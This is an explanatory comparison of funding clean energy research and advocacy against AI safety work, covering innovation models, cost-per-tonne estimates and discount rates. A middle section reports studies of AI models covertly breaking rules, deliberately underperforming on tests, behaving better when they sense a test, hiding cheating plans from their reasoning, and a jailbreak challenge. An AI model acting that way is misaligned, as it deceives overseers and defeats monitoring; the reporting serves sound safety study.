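The price effect favours the less advanced technology, because its products are expensive and an improvement is worth more. The market-size and productivity effects favour the more advanced one, because it has more customers and each improvement builds on better machines. If buyers can readily switch between clean and dirty products, these two effects win. With equal chances of success, and leaving out a small correction for research done in the same period, the ratio becomes:

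clean profit ÷ dirty profit ≈ (A_clean ÷ A_dirty)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

Here A is the productivity of each technology, α is the importance of machines in production, and ε measures how easily buyers substitute one input for the other. If α is one third and ε is 3, the exponent is 4/3. If clean technology is then half as productive as dirty technology, a scientist can expect about 40 per cent as much profit from working on it as from working on dirty technology. Every scientist therefore works on dirty technology, the productivity gap widens, and pollution eventually becomes catastrophic.

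A research subsidy can break the cycle. In this example, it has to make clean research about 2.5 times as profitable. The subsidy can shrink as clean technology improves, and once clean technology has caught up, scientists choose it without a subsidy. If clean productivity grows by 2 per cent a year while dirty productivity stands still, catching up takes 35 years.

Suppose the government waits 20 years, while dirty technology improves by 2 per cent a year and clean technology doesn't improve. Clean research must then become about 4.3 times as profitable, and catching up takes 55 years. In the model, it is therefore better to spend on research early, because each year of delay increases the subsidy and the time needed to catch up.

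The subsidy corrects for knowledge spillovers but not for pollution, so the best policy in the model also includes a carbon tax. A carbon tax alone could redirect research, but the government would have to set it higher than the pollution justifies, at a cost to people who still depend on dirty energy. In a later version of the model fitted to American data, relying on a carbon tax alone cost 1.9 per cent more than the best combination of tax and subsidy. Waiting fifty years to act was equivalent to losing 1.7 per cent of consumption for ever.

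Cheap clean energy can also enlarge the whole economy, which raises demand for dirty energy. In the model, a temporary subsidy prevents disaster only if ε is above 1 ÷ (1 − α), which is 1.5 in the example. Estimates of ε from 26 countries are between 2 and 3, so the condition probably holds in the sectors studied. It may not hold where clean substitutes are poor, as in long-distance aviation.

Other economists have found less favourable results for subsidies. Hart put the mechanism into a fuller model of the climate and the economy, and found that a carbon price alone gives 91 per cent of the benefit of the best policy, whereas research subsidies alone give 36 per cent. Subsidies therefore gain 36 points where no carbon price exists, compared with 9 when added to an ideal one. This makes the results more encouraging for a donor, because most of the world has a weak carbon price or none, and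 a donor can rarely change that.

The model also leaves out some limits on what a sudden burst of money can do. Clean inventions often build on dirty ones. For example, the first Tesla prototype was a petrol car with batteries in place of its engine. Work by Dugoua and Gerarden suggests that when gas prices jump, most of the extra clean inventions come from people already working on clean technology. If few others can switch, part of a larger budget will go to higher pay for existing specialists, at least until universities have trained more.

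In many places, solar power no longer competes with a much more productive technology, so the argument for early subsidies is weaker there. The argument still applies to technologies that are far behind, such as ways of making steel without coal.

### From a patent to lower emissions

Howell had no data on whether anyone installed the technologies developed by the firms she studied. To work out how much a patent lowers emissions, an analyst has to estimate whether the invention reaches the market, what it replaces, and how soon somebody else would have made it.

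Suppose a grant raises a new battery's chance of success from 4 to 5 per cent. The battery would avoid 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and without this firm a rival would have brought out the same battery four years later. The grant then averts an average of 400,000 tonnes, which is one per cent of 40 million. If the rival were only a year behind, the grant would avert 100,000 tonnes. Published estimates of cost per tonne averted depend on guesses at numbers like these, because Howell's method can't provide the numbers.

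Dugoua and Moscona cite evidence that uncertainty about environmental policy makes clean start-ups less likely to attract venture capital. In 2025 the American government froze grants and loans under its climate laws, which led to at least sixteen lawsuits. The firms Howell studied applied for grants between 1995 and 2013, when a Phase 1 grant nearly doubled a firm's chance of attracting venture capital. The same grant may achieve less now if investors no longer trust the government to keep its promises, or more if private money has become scarce.

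Good evidence on energy research is rare. In *Evaluating what works (or doesn't) in energy innovation policy*, Pless, Hepburn and Farrell suggest a cheap way to get more. An agency could choose its grant winners as usual, then randomly select some of them to work with a national laboratory. Comparing the two groups later would show whether collaboration helps, without funding weak projects at random. They also want agencies to give researchers access to existing data. Howell could use the confidential rankings only because she was an unpaid employee of the department.

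Dugoua and Moscona's December 2025 review treats basic questions about recent climate and industrial policies as still open, including how much of the investment would have happened without them. Cohen's (2026) overview of small-business grants across the American government describes the evidence for the energy programme as direct innovation outputs and wider spillovers, neither of which measures emissions.

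### What AI safety experiments measure

AI safety researchers can run cleaner experiments than economists in one respect, because they can train the same model with and without a safety technique. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, tried to stop models from taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained models to read and reason about a set of principles against such behaviour before acting, then tested them in more than 180 situations unlike those in training. OpenAI's o3 model acted covertly in 13 per cent of cases before the training and 0.4 per cent after it.

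That is a thirtyfold improvement on a clearly defined failure. But the models often recognised that they were being tested. Schoen and colleagues varied how much the models reasoned about being tested, and found that they behaved better when they recognised a test. The researchers could not rule out that this accounted for part of the improvement, so the improvement may be smaller when the models don't think they are being tested.

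Anthropic tested a different kind of protection in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025), adding filters to block requests for help with dangerous weapons and any answers that slip through. The filters cut the success rate of a large set of automatically generated attacks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. They refused only slightly more harmless requests but increased computing by about 24 per cent. Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system, and within a week four people had got past all eight levels of the challenge.

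These effects would be large in an economic study of batteries. But to convert one into a change in the probability of extinction, someone has to estimate several things the experiment did not measure: whether the failure could lead to extinction; whether the technique would work on much more capable systems, including any that try to defeat it; whether the companies building those systems would use it; and whether they would have had it in time anyway.

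Suppose covert action accounts for 20 per cent of the total risk, the technique has a 25 per cent chance of working on dangerous systems, half of the risk comes from developers who would adopt it, and there is a 20 per cent chance that nobody else would have found it in time. Multiplying these figures gives the share of the total risk that the research would remove, which is 0.5 per cent. If AI has a 3 per cent chance of causing extinction, the research would cut that chance by 0.015 percentage points. All four inputs are invented. If each were three times lower, the result would be 81 times lower, even with the same thirtyfold improvement in the laboratory.

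A battery that falls slightly short of its target is still useful, but an AI system that acts covertly in 0.4 per cent of cases would do so 4,000 times in a million similar tasks, and a single case could be serious if the system controlled something important. People might catch most of these cases and learn from them, though.

Nobody seems to have studied AI safety grants the way Howell studied energy grants. A large funder with records of applicants it nearly funded could compare them with those it did fund. This could at least show whether a grant keeps people in the field or leads to work that AI companies adopt. A sample of a few hundred applicants would give rough answers, and the results would not give a probability of extinction.

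### Laws, pledges and advocacy

Advocates for AI safety can cite laws and public commitments as results. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. AI safety groups sponsored both SB 53 and SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor had vetoed a year earlier.

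It is hard to say how much credit the advocates deserve. A state senator wrote the bills, companies lobbied to weaken them, and a panel of academics appointed after the veto influenced the second bill. If the advocates raised the chance of a law from 40 to 50 per cent, they deserve credit for a tenth of its value. That value is also uncertain, because a company can publish careful procedures without becoming any safer.

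Voluntary commitments are even weaker evidence. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published theirs in 2023, so the pledge can't have caused those, but it may have pushed slower companies to follow.

Campaigners have also asked companies to stop training AI systems. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Thousands of people signed it, but no leading developer paused in response, and one prominent signatory, Elon Musk, announced a new AI company less than four months later. The letter may still have made later action easier by getting politicians to discuss the danger. If a company does pause after an accident, the accident is probably the main reason, although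 earlier safety work may have helped the company notice it.

Advocates of energy research face the same problem of attribution, but their results are easier to measure because a research budget is a sum of money. If a think tank spends $1 million and raises the chance of an extra $500 million in research funding by one percentage point, it has added an expected $5 million in research funding. A funder can then apply what is known about the returns to energy research. The one percentage point is still a guess, and a think tank that wants another grant has a strong incentive to overestimate it.

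### Work that does harm

Some AI safety research has made AI more useful and may have sped up its development. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's judgements of its answers. Paul Christiano and colleagues, several of whom worked on AI safety, showed in 2017 that the method could teach behaviour that is hard to specify in code. In 2022 OpenAI used it to make language models follow instructions. People preferred one such model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, which set off a commercial race.

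Christiano replied to his critics in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that companies would soon have found reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or something nearly as good, because they had strong commercial reasons to look. He also thought researchers needed to learn how this simple method fails before they could develop better ones. The first argument is persuasive, but if companies would soon have done the work anyway, a donor who paid for it deserves little credit for the benefit as well as little blame for the harm.

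The net effect depends on how much a delay would lower the risk. Suppose a technique lowers the risk from AI by 2 per cent of its current level but brings dangerous systems forward, and each month of extra preparation would have lowered the risk by 1 per cent. The technique is still worth having if the systems arrive one month sooner, but does harm if they arrive three months sooner. Research on detecting dangerous behaviour is less likely to bring such systems forward than research on getting AI to follow instructions, though a good test can also show developers what to improve.

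Safety training can also hide a problem. In 2025 OpenAI researchers penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. Under strong pressure, the model learned to leave the plan out of its reasoning and kept cheating. The researchers advised developers not to train directly against a model's reasoning, so that the reasoning would remain useful as a warning. The result also favours safety research, because the researchers found the danger in an experiment while the stakes were low.

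Energy policy has also produced mistakes, mostly through deployment. From 2005 the United States required fuel companies to blend rising amounts of biofuel into petrol, and by the mid-2010s biofuels made up about 10 per cent of petrol consumption. But growing maize for ethanol used land that could have grown food, which pushed up food prices, and Dugoua and Moscona describe the ethanol's net benefit to the climate as disputed. The more advanced biofuels that the policy was meant to encourage never reached their targets. Many farmers came to depend on the demand for maize, which made the policy hard to undo.

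A cheaper fuel that is only somewhat cleaner can also delay the development of cleaner energy. American shale gas replaced coal, which emits far more carbon, but the shale boom also reduced patenting in clean energy. In one model in the same review, the boom raised American emissions in the long run.

To address the problem with biofuels, Dugoua and Moscona suggest rewarding results, such as lower emissions over a fuel's whole life, rather than one technology. Public lenders can also spread their money across many projects and expect some to fail. The federal programme that guaranteed a loan to Solyndra, a solar manufacturer that went bankrupt and became a symbol of waste in American politics, also lent to Tesla. Its overall losses were only about 2.3 per cent, less than it earned in interest. Research carries less risk of lock-in than deployment does, because studying several kinds of battery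 doesn't commit anyone to building the wrong one.

A badly chosen AI safety grant could increase the risk it was meant to reduce, whereas a failed energy grant usually wastes money and perhaps some years. A funder who knows little about AI safety therefore has a stronger reason to take expert advice before making such a grant.

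## Cost-effectiveness calculations for each cause

Grantmakers who lack measured outcomes often estimate the cost per tonne of emissions averted or per life saved by multiplying guesses. Several people have published such estimates for clean energy. An economist has modelled how much a country should spend on reducing AI risk, but he had to assume how well the spending works.

### The Let's Fund estimate

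Since 2019, about 2,000 people have given $1 million through Let's Fund to the Center for Clean Energy Innovation, part of a Washington think tank. Let's Fund expected the money to pay for more staff, reports and briefings for policymakers. In 2021, Congress passed an infrastructure law with about $42 billion for clean energy research and demonstration. In *Impact of our $1M crowdfunded grant*, Hillebrandt (2024) tried to estimate how much the Center had contributed to this and similar funding increases. His model has four inputs, each with a range of values.

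| Input | Low | Median | High | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in energy research budgets | $10 billion | $42 billion | $100 billion | about $50 billion |
| Share the Center moved from deployment to research | 0.1% | 2% | 10% | about 5% |
| Cost per tonne averted by research | $3 | $13 | $41 | about $20 |
| Cost per tonne averted by deployment | $100 | $500 | $1,000 | about $500 |

Hillebrandt ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value from each range and averages the results. In the simulation, the Center averted an average of about 0.5 billion tonnes, or $0.002 per tonne for a $1 million grant. He thinks most of the credit belongs to the Center and gives the donors a tenth of it, so their cost is $0.02 per tonne. The tenth is a rule of thumb. Nobody has measured how much less the Center would have achieved without the money, which is what a donor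 would want to know.

Multiplying the averages in the table by hand gives a less favorable result. Five per cent of $50 billion is $2.5 billion, which averts 125 million tonnes at $20 each. Deployment would have averted 5 million tonnes with the same money, so the gain is 120 million tonnes, at $0.008 per tonne. The medians give about 63 million tonnes, at $0.016. The published figure is four to eight times better than these, probably because the simulation includes cases where research is extremely cheap. If research has an even chance of costing $1 or $39 per tonne, its average cost is $20, but $100 averts 51 tonnes on average instead of 5. Averaging the tonnes this way is correct, but it makes the result depend heavily on the low end of the cost range, and the $3 used there comes from a report by the Center itself.

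The cost of deployment has little effect on the gain, which would fall only from 120 million to 100 million tonnes if deployment cost $100 per tonne instead of $500.

The share credited to the Center matters far more. Vasco Grilo, a commenter on Hillebrandt's post, pointed out that the average share in the final model was 5 per cent, 12.5 times the 0.4 per cent in an earlier version, and he preferred the lower figure. Hillebrandt had described the Center as one of "only hundreds" of key players, and an equal split among 250 of them gives each 0.4 per cent. Hillebrandt agreed that the share was the weakest part of his analysis. He said the final figure was higher mainly because he would not rule out an influence of 10 per cent, and that both estimates were roughly valid given what he knew. He had also lost access to the simulation software while writing up the results.

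Using Grilo's share raises the donors' cost from $0.02 to $0.25 per tonne. An equal split is also arbitrary, but it seems a safer starting point than a range whose average depends on a small chance of very large influence.

Some evidence suggests that the Center influenced policymakers. A House committee cited several of its reports in June 2020. John Kerry, later President Biden's climate envoy, endorsed its plan for a national energy innovation programme that September, and one of the Center's senior fellows joined his staff in January 2021. But policymakers were also responding to a pandemic, a change of government and tens of thousands of climate activists.

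Johannes Ackva, who manages Founders Pledge's climate fund, defended the grant in the same discussion without relying on the numbers. The think tank had told him in 2020 that the campaign had transformed its fundraising. It had co-written the most detailed plan for Biden's energy innovation policy, just before what was probably the largest expansion of such policy in decades. He thought that improving even one decision slightly would have justified the money, and that most small donors would otherwise have given to less effective climate groups. This is a good argument that the grant was more effective than typical climate giving, but it doesn't show that it was more effective than AI safety work. Ackva also makes similar grants himself, so he has an interest in the method.

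### Two further problems with the estimate

The $42 billion included about $22 billion for demonstration projects, $7 billion for the battery supply chain and $6.5 billion for capturing and removing carbon. But the model's middle estimate of $13 per tonne comes from a projection of what larger research budgets would achieve. A billion dollars spent on a few hydrogen plants may prevent far more or far fewer emissions than a billion spread across laboratories.

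Later governments can also undo a policy. In a separate estimate, Hillebrandt guessed that the Inflation Reduction Act, the much larger climate law of 2022, might avert 72 billion tonnes once long-term effects abroad are included, compared with about 4 billion tonnes of American emissions in the short term. If the Center improved the law by 0.1 to 1 per cent, it averted roughly 0.1 to 1 billion tonnes, at about one cent per tonne. He warned against taking such guesses literally. According to Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund Impact Report* (2025), Congress slashed the funding for renewables in July 2025 but kept tax credits for newer technologies. Any estimate that counted decades of benefits from the 2022 law is now too high.

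Let's Fund's older spreadsheet, *Cost-effectiveness of Clean Energy R&D policy research*, shows how wide the uncertainty was before anyone knew what Congress would do. It multiplies a research budget by a possible percentage increase and the chance that the think tank causes it. In the realistic case, an $11 billion budget might grow by 10 per cent, with a 5 per cent chance that the think tank is responsible. A $1.5 million project would therefore be expected to add about $55 million of research, or $37 per dollar spent. Dividing $13 per tonne by 37 gives about $0.37 per tonne.

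In the pessimistic case, each dollar of advocacy produces 40 cents of research, so averting a tonne costs $37.88 and the donor would do better to pay for research directly. In the optimistic case, averting a tonne costs one cent. Part of this range comes from assuming that a $500,000 grant would do far more than a $2 million one. The realistic estimate of $0.37 is close to the $0.25 that results from Grilo's correction, but both use the same figure of $13 per tonne, so they are not independent.

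### Carbon, carbon dioxide and the cost of direct research

Hillebrandt gives his costs per "tC", which usually means a tonne of carbon, but he must mean a tonne of carbon dioxide. He refers to averting "a ton CO₂", and he multiplies costs in the same unit by world emissions of about 50 billion tonnes a year, which is far too high for carbon alone. Confusing the two units would cause a large error, because burning a tonne of carbon produces about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

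However, one of the estimates he cites for direct public research confuses carbon with carbon dioxide. He gives three main figures, $3, $13 and $17 per tonne. According to the Let's Fund spreadsheet, the $17 comes from a 2011 paper by Bosetti and colleagues, who modelled about $3 trillion of extra research worldwide. The spreadsheet treats the 176 billion tonnes averted as carbon dioxide, but the emissions column is in billions of tonnes of carbon. The unit must be carbon, because the column shows 14.7 billion tonnes for 2045 with no extra research, which is less than half the carbon dioxide the energy system emitted in 2017. The 176 billion tonnes of carbon equal about 645 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the cost falls from $17 to about $4.70 per tonne.

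The $13 figure has a better basis. It comes from US Department of Energy projections in which doubling American research budgets costs $142 billion and averts about 11 billion tonnes of emissions between 2020 and 2040. The estimate leaves out emissions averted in other countries, which would also use the cheaper technology, and those averted after 2040, when the yearly saving is still growing. Both omissions make research look too expensive. However, the department has an incentive to overstate what a larger budget for itself would achieve.

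The $13 is also an average over the whole doubling. If returns are logarithmic, averting a tonne costs about $9 at the start of the doubling and about $19 at the end. The American budget roughly doubled in 2022, so the higher figure may be closer to today's marginal cost.

The $3 figure may be right, but a cautious donor shouldn't rely on it because the Center campaigns for bigger research budgets. The corrected range for direct research is about $3 to $13 per tonne, and $13 is the most cautious of the three estimates.

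### How Founders Pledge compares climate grants

Founders Pledge tries to avoid relying on a precise cost per tonne. Ackva, Sandkühler and Buxton-Walsh (2021) argue in *A guide to the changing landscape of high-impact climate philanthropy* that nobody can know a grant's exact cost-effectiveness, but a donor can still be roughly right about which grants do more good. They look for "impact multipliers", reasons to expect a grant to do better than average.

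A climate donor can achieve more with the same money by funding what other donors overlook. In 2021 industry received only about 2 per cent of climate philanthropy, and most money for clean electricity went to renewables rather than nuclear power. Patient donors who accept the risk of failure also have an advantage, because others want quick and safe results. Advocacy can multiply the effect of a donation, since governments spend so much more than donors do. So can changing a technology's whole path, as early support did for solar panels. Finally, the donor should check that the grant does more than help a government meet a target it would have met anyway.

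If advocacy makes a grant ten times as effective as average, a neglected technology triples that, and good timing doubles it, the grant is 60 times as effective as average. If each multiplier is 1.5 times its true value, the true figure is about 18, so the grant still looks good. But multiplying the factors works only if they are independent. Nuclear power may be neglected because voters dislike it, which would also make advocacy for it less effective. Ackva and colleagues advise considering such linked uncertainties together.

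Founders Pledge also counts some tonnes as more important to avert than others. In *How philanthropy can drive systematic climate risk reduction*, Ackva says he aims to minimise expected damage rather than emissions, because damage rises faster than temperature. In one model that Ackva and colleagues use, damage grows about fivefold between 1.5°C and 3°C of warming and another eightfold between 3°C and 6°C. On those figures, averting a tonne in the hotter range prevents more than four times as much damage. A grant for reactors that matter only if renewables stall, when warming would be greater, could therefore prevent more damage per dollar than its cost per tonne suggests.

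In 2025 Founders Pledge granted $38.8 million this way. When Breakthrough Energy, the largest funder of energy innovation policy, closed its policy programme in March, Founders Pledge gave $3.5 million within a month so former staff could continue their work. Founders Pledge describes its advocacy grants as working through a chain of effects, from a charity's work to a change in policy, then to conditions at home and finally to emissions abroad. Hostile politics can make the policy harder to win, companies may not trust it to last, and a later government may repeal it. If each risk halved the expected benefit, a cost of $0.25 per tonne would rise to $2.

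This method suits a donor who has already chosen climate change. A grant rated at 60 times the average climate grant can't be ranked against an AI safety grant until somebody estimates what the average climate grant achieves in lives or dollars.

### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values a life at about $10 million, the figure American agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual GDP per head (about $85,000). Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

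Willingness to pay is only half of the problem, because the money also has to reduce the risk. In the model, a person divides income between consumption and safety for some years, after which a single catastrophe either happens or does not. The best choice is where the last dollar spent on safety does as much good as the last dollar consumed:

share spent on safety ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life

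Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones thinks an effectiveness of at least 0.01 is plausible. If the risk is 1 per cent and a remaining life is worth 180 times a year's consumption, the product of the three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent.

For the full model he needs to know how the risk falls as spending grows. If *g* is total spending, measured in years of GDP, his formula amounts to:

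remaining risk = risk that money can't remove + removable risk × (1 − ξ)^*g*

The symbol ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline case, the initial risk is 1 per cent, half of it is removable, ξ is 0.5 and the catastrophe would come in ten years. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year. This adds up to 1.58 years of GDP and removes two-thirds of the removable risk, leaving a total risk of 0.67 per cent. The best share falls to 8.3 per cent if the initial risk is 0.5 per cent, or to 7.2 per cent if ξ is instead 0.2.

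Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different inputs. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 per cent, and it was at least 1 per cent in 65.1 per cent of the runs. These results place no value on future generations. Modest spending is worthwhile in most runs because a life is worth far more than a year's consumption, and the catastrophe would kill everyone.

The 65.1 per cent depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it is not the probability that such spending is justified. He treated every value of ξ between 0 and 0.99 as equally likely, so in the average run spending a year of GDP removes about half of the removable risk, a figure no experiment supports. A reader who thinks money can do very little to reduce the risk would choose lower values and find far fewer runs that favour spending.

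In 33.1 per cent of the runs the best amount was zero. By Jones's approximation, spending is worthwhile only if

ξ × years until the catastrophe × willingness to pay > 1

where willingness to pay is the value of removing all the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the baseline case this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. The best amount falls to zero if spending is five times less effective, or if the initial risk is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent. With the other baseline values unchanged, the cutoff is a risk of about 0.3 per cent. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent for extinction from AI covers the whole period to 2100, so their figure for the next decade could well fall below it.

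One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, roughly a hundred times the $3 billion assumed earlier for AI risk work worldwide. It would pay for almost a million workers at $300,000 each. If the model's assumptions about effectiveness hold, current spending is far too low. The model estimates the best total for a whole country, but it does not show that the next $1 million would do more good in AI safety than in clean energy.

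The same way of valuing benefits could also justify a great deal of energy research. The baseline figure of 3 means that the first dollar spent on AI safety produces about $3 of benefit to Americans. At a social cost of carbon of $185 per tonne, research that averts a tonne of CO2 for $13 produces about $14 of benefit worldwide per dollar. The two figures count benefits to different people, so they don't show which is the better use of money, but a high value of life does not favour AI safety alone.

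### Break-even risk reduction in present lives

Lives are a simpler common unit, because they require no money value for a death. The comparison below is this reference's own arithmetic, not a published estimate. It asks how much $1 million of AI safety work must cut the probability of extinction to save as many people, on average, as $1 million of clean energy spending:

break-even risk reduction = 1,000,000 ÷ (cost per tonne × tonnes per death × 8.2 billion people)

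In Bressler's mortality model, every 4,434 tonnes of CO2 emitted causes one death. If energy research averts emissions at $13 per tonne, it saves a life for about $57,600, so $1 million saves about 17 people. To save as many people in expectation with the same money, AI safety work would have to reduce the probability of human extinction by 17 ÷ 8.2 billion (the world's population), or about 2 in a billion.

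| Energy spending | Cost per tonne | Cost per life | Break-even cut per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct research | $13 | $57,600 | 2 in a billion |
| Advocacy, with Grilo's share | $0.25 | $1,100 | 1.1 in ten million |
| Advocacy, Hillebrandt's donor figure | $0.02 | $89 | 1.4 in a million |

The last row's estimate of $0.02 per tonne for energy advocacy is hard to believe. It would make advocacy about a hundred times as cost-effective as saving a life for $10,000, and Hillebrandt notes that bed nets or cash can save one for less than that. Advocacy would also be better than almost anything else a donor could fund. Such opportunities may occasionally exist, but an error in the chain of guesses is more likely.

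Direct energy research does worse than bed nets if only heat deaths count, so a donor who cares only about saving present lives should require AI safety work to beat bed nets as well. If bed nets save a life for $10,000, AI safety work must cut existential risk by at least 12 in a billion per $1 million, about six times the threshold for beating direct energy research.

The calculation leaves out several things that could change the result:

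- Bressler's figure assumes more warming than current policies imply. If the true number of tonnes per death is three times as high, every threshold in the table falls by two-thirds.
- It omits deaths from air pollution, roughly one for every 9,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide (3.6 million a year, against energy emissions of about 33 billion tonnes in 2017). Counting those deaths at the average rate raises the thresholds by about half.
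- It omits cheaper energy for poor households, crop losses and all other harm from warming that doesn't kill people through heat.
- It counts deaths rather than years of life lost, which favours energy.
- On the AI side, it ignores disasters that kill some people but not everyone, and permanent loss of control without extinction.
- It gives no weight to future generations.
- Some of the people Bressler counts are not yet born, so "present lives" is only approximate on the energy side.

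### What AI safety money might buy

*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* points out that a randomised trial of risk reduction would require testing different strategies on several copies of the world. It also suggests lowering an estimate in proportion to the number of people or steps the result depends on.

Jones's paper contains two guesses about the effect of money, and they give very different results at today's level of spending. In his baseline case, spending one year of American GDP, about $29 trillion, removes half of the removable risk. The first $1 million cuts the probability of extinction by about 0.12 in a billion, which saves about one life on average. Direct energy research at $13 per tonne would save about eighteen times as many lives for the same money.

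He also guesses that 1 per cent more spending lowers the risk by at least 0.01 per cent of its current level. Suppose the world will spend $3 billion a year for ten years and the risk is 1 per cent. An extra $300 million then cuts the risk by one in a million, or about 3 in a billion for each $1 million. This is slightly better than direct energy research. If only the estimated $300 million a year for alignment and control counts as existing spending, each extra $1 million cuts the risk by about 33 in a billion, which is also better than bed nets at $10,000 per life saved.

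The two guesses differ because they make different assumptions about small budgets. In the baseline formula, a dollar in the first million does hardly more than the billionth dollar after it. In the other guess, each dollar does more when little is already being spent, much as with logarithmic returns. Jones offered this second guess for a rough calculation of the best total, so applying it to a field that spends far less goes beyond its intended use. Whether AI safety beats energy research when counting only present lives therefore depends on how much more a dollar does in a neglected field.

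The thresholds are easier to judge as a share of the risk. We again assume that the world will spend $3 billion a year on AI risk for ten years, and that returns are logarithmic. For the next $1 million to break even, doubling that spending would have to remove the following share of the risk.

| Energy alternative | If the risk is 3% | If the risk is 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| Direct research at $13 per tonne | 0.15% | 1.2% |
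| Advocacy at $0.25 per tonne | 8% | 60% |
| Advocacy at $0.02 per tonne | 95% | impossible |

AI safety work would not need to achieve much to be as cost-effective as direct clean energy research, even if the risk from AI is only 0.38 per cent, as superforecasters estimate. It seems quite possible that doubling the work would remove 1 per cent of that risk, though sceptics of today's methods could disagree. However, AI safety work in general would have to be extremely effective to match clean energy advocacy.

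### Comparing research with research and advocacy with advocacy

The advocacy rows compare the average of all AI safety work with a hand-picked campaign that influenced public budgets at an unusually good moment. This is unfair to AI safety, because its donors can also choose between research and advocacy. Comparing AI advocacy with direct clean energy research would be equally unfair to clean energy.

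In the earlier illustration of research, a technique against covert behaviour by AI systems cut the chance of extinction by 0.015 percentage points. If it cost $10 million, each $1 million reduced that chance by 15 in a million, about 7,000 times the threshold for energy research. The technique would still roughly break even if each of the four invented inputs were nine times too high. But the illustration assumes the research has already succeeded in the laboratory. If only one project in 100 gets that far, the advantage shrinks to about 70 times, and it would disappear if each input were only about three times too high.

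Suppose $1 million of advocacy raises the chance of passing a law by one percentage point in either field. The energy law provides $42 billion for research that would not otherwise happen. The expected gain is $420 million of research, which averts about 32 million tonnes at $13 per tonne. The donor pays $0.03 per tonne, though taxpayers pay for the research. To save as many lives, the AI law would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.009 percentage points if it passed, which is 0.3 per cent of a 3 per cent risk or 2.3 per cent of a 0.38 per cent risk.

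A law that forced developers to prove a system safe before releasing it might achieve either, but one that only made companies publish the procedures they already follow might achieve neither. The energy law could also achieve less than expected, for instance if Congress took the $42 billion from other research or cancelled it a few years later.

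## Philosophical arguments about discount rates and moral weights

In the break-even figures for AI safety work, a death from heat in 2090 counts the same as a death next year, and people who would never be born if humanity died out count for nothing. Both are moral choices, and other defensible choices can change the break-even point by a factor of thousands.

### The Ramsey rule

Energy research costs money now and prevents harm over decades or centuries. To compare the cost with the benefit, economists usually take the discount rate from a formula named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published the underlying theory in 1928:

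r = d + η × g

Here r is the yearly discount rate for money, and d is pure time preference, the part of r that discounts welfare only because it comes later. Consumption per person grows at a yearly rate of g, and η (eta) measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as its owner gets richer. If η is 1, a dollar does half as much good for someone with twice the income, and if η is 2, it does a quarter as much. The second term discounts future dollars because people will probably be richer.

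The best-known dispute about these numbers followed the *Stern Review* (2006), a report on climate economics that Nicholas Stern led for the British government. The review called for large, immediate cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, whose own model favoured a slower start, replied in 2007 that the urgency came mostly from Stern's discount rate.

| | d | η | g | r | Value today of $100 of harm in 100 years |
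|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $25 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $0.47 |

Stern's figure in the last column is about fifty times Nordhaus's. Most of the argument was about pure time preference (d), but changing d alone accounts for only a factor of four, and the rest comes from η and g.

Stern thought that a person's date of birth has no more moral importance than their place of birth. The only reason he accepted for a positive d was that humanity might not survive to enjoy the benefits. His 0.1 per cent is a guess at the yearly chance of extinction, which implies a chance of nearly 10 per cent over a century.

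Nordhaus wanted the discount rate to match the return investors actually earn. If capital returns 5.5 per cent a year, a dollar invested today grows to over $200 in a century, and our descendants might prefer the $200 to a project that uses the same dollar to spare them $25 of damage. The argument is good if someone invests the money and leaves it to the people who suffer the damage. A donor with a fixed sum to give away this decade usually doesn't plan to do this.

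Partha Dasgupta, another Cambridge economist, pointed out that under Stern's values (d of 0.1 per cent and η of 1), a simple growth model with a 4 per cent return on capital implies that the present generation should save 97.5 per cent of its income. Raising η to 2 halves that, so the awkward result may come from Stern's η rather than his d. *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), by Moritz Drupp and colleagues, surveyed about 200 experts. Their most common answer for pure time preference was zero, and the median was 0.5 per cent. More than three-quarters could accept an overall discount rate of 2 per cent.

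### The social cost of carbon at three rates

In December 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published new estimates of the social cost of carbon, using a central discount rate of 2 per cent. *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* lists the estimates by year of emission, in 2020 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide.

| Year of emission | 2.5% | 2% | 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
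| 2020 | $120 | $190 | $340 |
| 2030 | $140 | $230 | $380 |
| 2050 | $200 | $310 | $480 |

If research averts a tonne for $13, the 2020 values give a benefit of about $9, $15 or $26 per dollar. Changing the discount rate by one percentage point therefore changes the value of energy research almost threefold. EPA's choice among three damage models changed its 2020 figures by less than a fifth.

Averting a tonne of emissions becomes more valuable over time because later emissions enter a hotter and richer world. Averting a tonne in 2050 is valued at $310. Discounted to 2020 at 2 per cent a year, that is $171, only a tenth less than the $190 for a tonne averted in 2020. Research that takes thirty years to cut emissions therefore loses little of its value to discounting.

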